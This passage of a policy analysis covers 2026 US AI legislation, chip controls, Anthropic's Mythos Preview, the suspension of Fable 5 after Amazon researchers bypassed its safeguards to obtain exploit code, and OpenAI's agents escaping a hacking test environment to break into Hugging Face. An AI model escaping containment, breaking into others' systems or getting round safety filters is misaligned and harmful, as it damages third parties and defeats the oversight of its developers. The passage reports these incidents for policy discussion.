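If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the copier would have 32 billion tokens. Training a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time on all of them would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold in SB 53. Chip controls could hardly prevent a training run that small. They matter more if, as Anthropic also reported, a laboratory uses Claude to create tasks and grade answers for reinforcement learning, because training a model through repeated attempts can use far more computing power.

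### Bills against copying

On 15 April, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. Moolenaar chairs the committee that had received OpenAI's memo nine weeks earlier. The bill would require the government to assess cases of copying and publish a list of the foreign organisations responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The Edge Singapore described the bill as Congress's first significant step on a growing concern of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which fear, among other things, that imitators will take their customers.

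The developers' influence is fairly easy to trace here. At a hearing the day after the bill was introduced, Mahmood repeated Anthropic's figures and quoted both companies' recommendations. He also told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated earlier accusations against DeepSeek, but one of the two articles he cited was about OpenAI's own investigation and the other was about a statement by the White House's AI adviser. This is close to what Wagner called information capture, because only the companies held the records.

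But the House Select Committee on China needed little persuading. A year earlier, its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* had called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and described its model as apparently built with stolen American technology.

The White House claimed to have information of its own. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a memo on foreign distillation campaigns that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed on 23 April. If American agencies had detected the copying independently, this would be the best available support for the companies' claims. But the government did not publish the information, and some of it may have come from the companies. ASIS International notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such activity to Congress. Kratsios also made Anthropic's argument that copying lets foreign developers strip out safety protections.

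The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but criticises the House bill for defining copying too broadly, largely by whether someone broke a company's terms of service. Under this definition, the U.S. government could punish foreign competitors for breaking terms that a developer wrote, whereas SB 53 holds a developer to a document it wrote itself. The U.S. Senate's later *BLADE Act* (2026) protects authorised training as legitimate research, but whether training is authorised again depends on the model owner's contract.

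### Chip controls and the Nvidia scandal

Three other bills would restrict the chip trade. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would help officials track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

Developers have commercial reasons to want such controls, which would leave Chinese competitors with less computing power and might make chips easier for American companies to buy. The second benefit was explicit in the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Anthropic says it has consistently supported export controls. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI also supported the new restrictions by November 2026.

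In 2025 the developers' warnings had not prevented two decisions in Nvidia's favour. With White House backing, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law to which Congress often attaches other measures. In December, a month after Anthropic's espionage report, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

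Congress had returned to the subject well before the scandal at Nvidia. In July 2026 legislators moved to put all three chip bills into the next defence act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The full House had passed its version of the act by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The accusations of copying probably helped build support. After the April committee votes, Moolenaar cited China's attempts to steal AI models as a reason to modernise export controls (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*).

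Then Nvidia lost much of its credibility. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how this turned attention to the administration's licences. Records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May.

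Leaders of both parties in the House then backed adding chip restrictions to the final act. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed, shortly before his committee questioned Huang on television. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying the bills had survived with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the act itself, which it has done every year for half a century.

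The administration usually lobbies for changes during the final negotiations, and Nvidia won at that stage in 2025. The scandal is therefore the most likely reason that the bills got through this stage in 2026, although they might have done so anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic argued for the controls over a longer period, but they had made some of the same arguments in 2025 and lost. Legislators circulated the BLADE Act, which dealt with the developers' own complaint about copying, with other proposals in November, but it was not one of the three bills Scott cleared.

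### The case for believing the developers

A company that sincerely feared misuse of AI by a hostile state would ask for much the same policy as one that only wanted to weaken its Chinese competitors. Karnofsky's hypothetical company Magma would be in the same position, so a financial motive alone doesn't show whether a company's fear is sincere.

Several points support the developers. Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of copying their models. Anthropic disclosed that its own safeguards had failed, and it gives up business from Chinese customers. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes it much more plausible that AI could carry out most of an intrusion, though it does not help identify the hackers of 2025. Critics quoted by Tom's Hardware accept that the companies' fears are real. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, attributes the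 companies' position to a mixture of safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute considers many of their views on safety genuine, but warns against letting them form a "safety cartel".

Commercial anxiety about Chinese models has grown. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. All the American accusers have a commercial interest in limiting this competition, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them stood to lose from the accusations. Nvidia had the opposite interest on chips, but it could not inspect Anthropic's logs. CAISI or UK AISI could inspect them in confidence and publish a judgement on whether they support the accusations.

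Even if every accusation is true, there are possible responses besides chip controls. A law requiring developers to verify the identity of their heaviest users might have made both the espionage and the copying harder. It would also have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic did not ask for such a law in either of its reports.

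## Claude Mythos Preview and the federal review of new models

In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the danger posed by its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Outside testers could examine this danger themselves. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. Two months later President Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting rule, signed an order on government testing of new models.

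Anthropic was suing the same government at the time. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes how the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted them for "all lawful purposes". Contract talks broke down, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic could still work for civilian agencies while the case continued, so it had a strong reason to show them what its technology could do.

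### The briefings and Project Glasswing

Before the limited release, Anthropic briefed senior officials on how attackers and defenders could use the model. The talks included staff from CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* attributes this account to an unnamed company official.

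Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* reported that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) adds that Anthropic found such flaws in every operating system and browser it tested. In another test, the model escaped from a secure environment when testers asked it to try, and then emailed one of its developers.

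That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urged Wall Street leaders to use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems. UK AISI had not yet published its tests, so the two men were relying on Anthropic's account or on evidence the public had not seen. On 17 April Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". By then the budget office was preparing protections that might let federal agencies use Mythos.

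Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It launched with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

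### What the independent tests confirmed

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was the first published government test of the claims. Testers placed the model on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and told it to attack. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

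Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. At Anthropic's launch prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, using the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before discounts, which many criminal groups could afford.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The second network in the table, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment.

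| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version's success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely.

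These tests confirmed that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network without human help once someone had given it access. They could not establish whether it would succeed against a well-defended one, because the simulated networks had no security staff fighting back and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also built the flaws into the networks, so the tests were poor evidence for Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find unknown flaws in the world's most heavily tested software.

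Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined that claim by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. This evidence was not entirely separate, because the benchmarks included AISI's tests and some scores from the developers.

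The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch nevertheless concluded that the claims were not just hype, partly because Mythos seemed to raise fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

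According to Epoch, the results in April and May differed because AISI first tested an early version of the model. Glasswing's partners had received the stronger version on 7 April, so the government's first published results understated the capabilities of the model that about 50 organisations were already using. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access can test only the version it gives them.

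### The case against withholding the model

Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. In April an unnamed administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and that this was working. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* describes relations with the White House improving while the Pentagon remained hostile. Investors were also paying attention, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and filed its first confidential papers shortly before the June order.

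Epoch's findings contradict the accusation that Anthropic invented the danger, but a true warning could still bring the company good publicity. Karnofsky's hypothetical company, Magma, would have shown its strongest system only to cautious parties, whereas Anthropic announced its model publicly. Keeping the model secret would have been difficult, because *Fortune* had revealed its existence in March and a programme involving dozens of companies was unlikely to stay hidden. Anthropic also gave up two months of ordinary sales of its best model.

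Another problem with selective access is that Anthropic chose who could use a powerful tool. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia got early access, while smaller companies had to wait. Anthropic replied that it had selected organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

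This answer works well for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, whose repairs protect people who never use Mythos, but less well for a bank such as JPMorganChase, because fixing its internal systems mainly protects the bank and its customers. The government may also have restricted access to the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials opposed a plan to admit more companies because they thought Anthropic lacked the computing power, but Anthropic denied a shortage.

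Anthropic also argued that the head start would be short because it expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months. GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos version's score on The Last Ones in about a month. By November, security teams could apply to use the latest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, at less than a third of the original price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Wider access and lower prices reduce the original partners' advantage, but Anthropic still decides which applicants qualify.

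### How voluntary testing works

A developer that agrees to testing gives CAISI or UK AISI access to an unreleased model, and sometimes to the safeguards that will accompany it. The evaluators run their own tests and tell the developer what they found. The developer may then fix a problem or postpone the launch, but neither body can order it to.

No law sets a timetable for these reviews. The US government and UK AISI tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in June, in the weeks before its launch. UK AISI published reports on Mythos Preview that included the model's scores, the test methods and their limits. But the public learned of CAISI's verdict on Fable's safeguards from a statement by Anthropic, which said CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers cannot tell from the statement what the researchers tried or whether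 they had reservations.

Much of this system existed before Mythos. By June 2026 Anthropic had worked with US agencies on such tests for nearly two years. In early May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported the agreements alongside the first news of a possible executive order.

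### From the April talks to the June order

In the last week of April, the White House's cyber office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the dangers of advanced models. White House officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a review. On 4 May *The New York Times* reported that Trump was considering an order that could give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have early access to models without the power to block their release. A White House official dismissed talk of orders as "speculation".

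People at the leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures. They also wanted defenders to get the new tools quickly.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The change reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from leaders of technology companies (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

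The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted 14 days and that the final order allowed 30, which is about four-fifths of the way from 90 to 14. Together with the reported phone calls, this change is fairly good evidence that companies weakened the order, though it does not show which ones.

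Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

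The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model was likely to be covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government could choose those partners together. The order ruled out using these provisions to create any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

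Its mandatory parts applied to federal agencies. For example, CISA had to issue directives on defending civilian government systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies could voluntarily coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

| Question | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did developers have to take part? | Yes, by filing reports | No |
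| Which models did it cover? | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that pass a secret threshold for cyber capability |
| What did the government receive? | Results of the developer's own tests | Access to the model |
| Which dangers did it address? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks |
| Could it stop a release? | No | No |

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order could give officials better evidence, because they would test the model themselves instead of reading a company's results. It also used a threshold based on capabilities, the kind Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred. But a developer with something to hide could decline to take part, and outsiders could not check the threshold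 because it was secret.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. It directed agencies to adopt the best models quickly and to ensure that no supplier could disable or restrict a system the armed forces depended on. Agencies had to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against these policies, but could grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum did not require review of commercial models before release.

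The memorandum named no company, but its rule about suppliers fits the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic, and its exceptions could let an agency keep using Anthropic's models. The memorandum also told agencies to help willing companies protect their models from distillation, a form of copying that OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about in February.

### How much Mythos changed

Officials had begun work on a security framework before Mythos appeared, according to one person familiar with the talks cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Under that framework, the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments planned to use. The framework dealt with government purchases, unlike the June order, which dealt with the models companies release.

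The evidence that Mythos influenced the June order is stronger. The meetings with companies followed the announcement of Mythos, and the order's system of early access for trusted partners closely resembles Glasswing. Anthropic also says it worked with the government for ten weeks from around 21 April, while officials developed the approach in the order. This shows that the company had an opportunity to influence the text, but not which words it suggested.

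Mythos probably affected when the government acted more than whether it acted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities within weeks, and officials would have faced the same questions about it. Anthropic's early warning gave officials more time to answer them, and gave Anthropic a place in the discussion while it was still in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but had stronger safeguards. When it detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, it passed the request to a less capable model. Anthropic could not yet separate attackers from defenders precisely, so it deliberately blocked many harmless requests too.

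At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

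The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The bypass made Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the government never published its side of the argument.

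Government review helped to end the suspension as well as cause it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) wrote on 27 June that it was unclear exactly what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials.

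The suspension showed how little protection the June order gave developers. The order ruled out compulsory clearance under its own provisions, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to take a model off the market. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. After Fable's suspension, a developer would have to think hard before refusing such a request.

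Anthropic responded by promising the government more support than before: earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and a large amount of computing power for their tests. This support would help agencies that cannot easily pay for such work, but it would also make them more dependent on a company they are supposed to check.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

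- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same things. If officials had used this scale in June, they would have had less reason to suspend Fable. Anthropic therefore has an interest in how the scale is designed. But the criteria are sensible, and Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is helping to write them.

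Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process, enacted by Congress, that applied the same rules to every frontier developer. This went further than its position on SB 1047 in 2024, when it opposed most enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic made the request weeks before the Hugging Face breach led to wider calls for mandatory testing.

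## The campaign for binding federal rules after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment built to measure their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, the platform that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Developers had until then mostly warned legislators about what other people might do with a future model, but now their own failures were evidence for regulation. This evidence was easier to believe than most of what they had supplied before, because it embarrassed them and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack.

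The breach also exposed a gap in the law. California's SB 53 generally requires a report on loss of control over a model only when someone is injured or killed as a result, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the disclosure rules then in force.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

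On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

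This definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but leaves out other failures, such as an agent that escapes onto the internet without breaking into anything. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had accused OpenAI of weakening SB 53, still welcomed the request. He thought many policymakers did not yet realise a model could be dangerous before its release, and that it helped to hear this from OpenAI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more critical, pointing out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

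On 9 September, with only days left in California's legislative session, OpenAI turned to Congress with a longer list of requests. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) presented the list as a response to the growing abilities of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and to signs that AI was speeding up AI research. He asked for mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning pursuing a goal in ways that violate what people intended. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

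He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks | The state and the organisations that apply |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency | Auditors |
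| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines for making it, to screen orders under federal standards | Those companies |

All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement could influence only the governor's decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom had signed two of them that Tuesday, but the article did not name them. In a post that Wednesday, Lehane described all four as still on their way to Newsom.

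On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first part of the essay in which he later recommended waiting periods for new models. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

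### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress already had a bill that covered much of this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The breach gave the bill's supporters a new argument but did not prompt the bill, which grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan had released on 4 June.

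The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI, both over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government and report risks from internal use |
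| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, both over three years | Retain a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The June draft used annual revenue of $500 million as its test, as California and New York do. The July version would cover some companies that those laws largely do not, such as a start-up with rich investors and few customers. A company that spent $1.5 billion over three years and earned $60 million would have to publish a framework and pay for audits. If it earned $40 million, it would have only the basic duties, no matter how dangerous its model was.

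Under this bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain, whereas SB 53 lets a developer follow a poor one. The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

For very large developers, a second outside body, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. To get a licence, it would have to satisfy the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would assess the developer at least every six months, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would send its findings to the government and the developer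 at the same time, so the company could not edit them first.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be difficult because nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe with any precision. A verifier that valued future medical discoveries highly could justify accepting considerable risk.

A developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The bill has no penalty for simply rejecting the advice, though it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A verifier that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

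The duty to retain a verifier does not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. An administration that disliked the law could delay this duty indefinitely by not licensing any verifiers.

Fines for most violations could reach $1 million per day, so a developer that ignored a requirement for 30 days could owe $30 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue under the federal law, which would give some protection if the Justice Department chose not to enforce it.

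### The power to stop a model

If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, and would normally do so in stages.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
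3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The Secretary then has to decide within 30 days of the request.
4. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary would run the hearing, so the department that issued the order would also conduct the first review. A court could review the order's merits only once the order was final.

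Developers would also gain a protection that Anthropic lacked in June, when a Commerce Department letter without specific reasons led it to take Fable 5 offline for 18 days. Under the bill, a suspension order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the suspension. Such an order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who gave a different reason, such as ordinary export control, could still use their other powers.

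### OpenAI's list and the bill compared

In its September list, OpenAI said it expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, but it did not endorse the FRONTIER Act by name.

| OpenAI's request | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|
| Common testing requirements | Minimum federal rules, but each verifier proposes its own tests |
| Independent assessment | Yes, for very large developers |
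| Stronger cybersecurity | Frameworks must cover the security of model weights, with no specific rule on containing models during tests |
| Clear rules on reporting incidents | Reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury |
| Monitoring for misaligned behaviour | No general duty, but verifiers assess how very large developers monitor risks |
| Written notice to organisations that a model has hacked | None |
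| Shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself | None |
| Greater national preparedness | No separate programme |
| Agreed standards for slowing or stopping development | Emergency orders, but no standards set in advance |
| Rules only for a handful of leading companies | The heaviest duties apply only to them, but anyone above the compute threshold has some |
| No restrictions on open-weight models as such | No ban, though publishing a model's weights can require a new report |

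OpenAI asked for more than the bill contained on several points, and two of them, notice to victims and monitoring, bear directly on the Hugging Face breach. The bill lists loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the breach. But OpenAI would have reported it to the Commerce Department, and Hugging Face would have had no right to be told. A general duty to monitor models would also be more useful than a reporting rule alone, because a developer that does not monitor its agents may never learn that it has something to report.

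The Next Web argued that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, so federal law would burden only smaller companies. That is too strong, since a duty to notify victims would have embarrassed OpenAI more than anyone else that summer. The article also lists a compulsory alignment test before deployment among the company's demands, but Lehane mentioned such a test only as something OpenAI had introduced for Astra and did not ask Congress to require it of everyone.

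Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

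### Sacks's challenge to slow down

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, answered Amodei's essay the next day. In a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), he wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they should slow down and stop pretending they needed "anyone else's permission". He argued that the two companies set the pace for everyone and had claimed their lead was growing. He also thought they had ordinary business reasons for caution, since a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable products. Demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look to him like "blackmail of the public".

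This is a better argument than his complaint about SB 53 because it does not depend on claims about start-ups. A company that believes its next model could cause a catastrophe has a duty not to build it, whatever Congress does. Both companies accepted part of this in practice when they paused some training in 2026.

A long pause could let competitors catch up. Sacks assumed a comfortable lead over everyone else, but Mozilla's September estimate put the best open-weight models only a little over four months behind. After a six-month pause, the strongest model in the world could be one that anyone can download. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leaders were in a position to slow down and doubted that xAI would do so voluntarily. A company can therefore sincerely believe that it should slow down and also that doing so alone would achieve little.

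### The worry about a cartel

Companies could try to solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together. OpenAI representatives told reporters they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Sacks called suspending antitrust law for this purpose a licence to "form a cartel".

His concern is serious because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from making agreements such as one to delay new products, and American courts are reluctant to accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. An exemption for AI companies would have to distinguish an agreement to delay a dangerous training run from an agreement to keep prices high, and officials would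 depend on the companies to tell them which kind of agreement they had made.

Binding rules are one way to avoid that problem. If the law requires every leading developer to pause under the same conditions, the companies do not need a private agreement, and a public authority decides when the pause ends. The FRONTIER Act contains neither an antitrust exemption nor an automatic pause, so developers that wanted a coordinated slowdown would get only the Secretary's emergency power.

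Sacks also suspected the companies of wanting an approval process to replace product liability. The FRONTIER Act does not do this either. It still lets people sue developers under ordinary law, but protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they acted with wilful misconduct. That protection would encourage organisations to become verifiers, but would also remove one reason for them to be careful. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous.

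### Costs for smaller and open-weight developers

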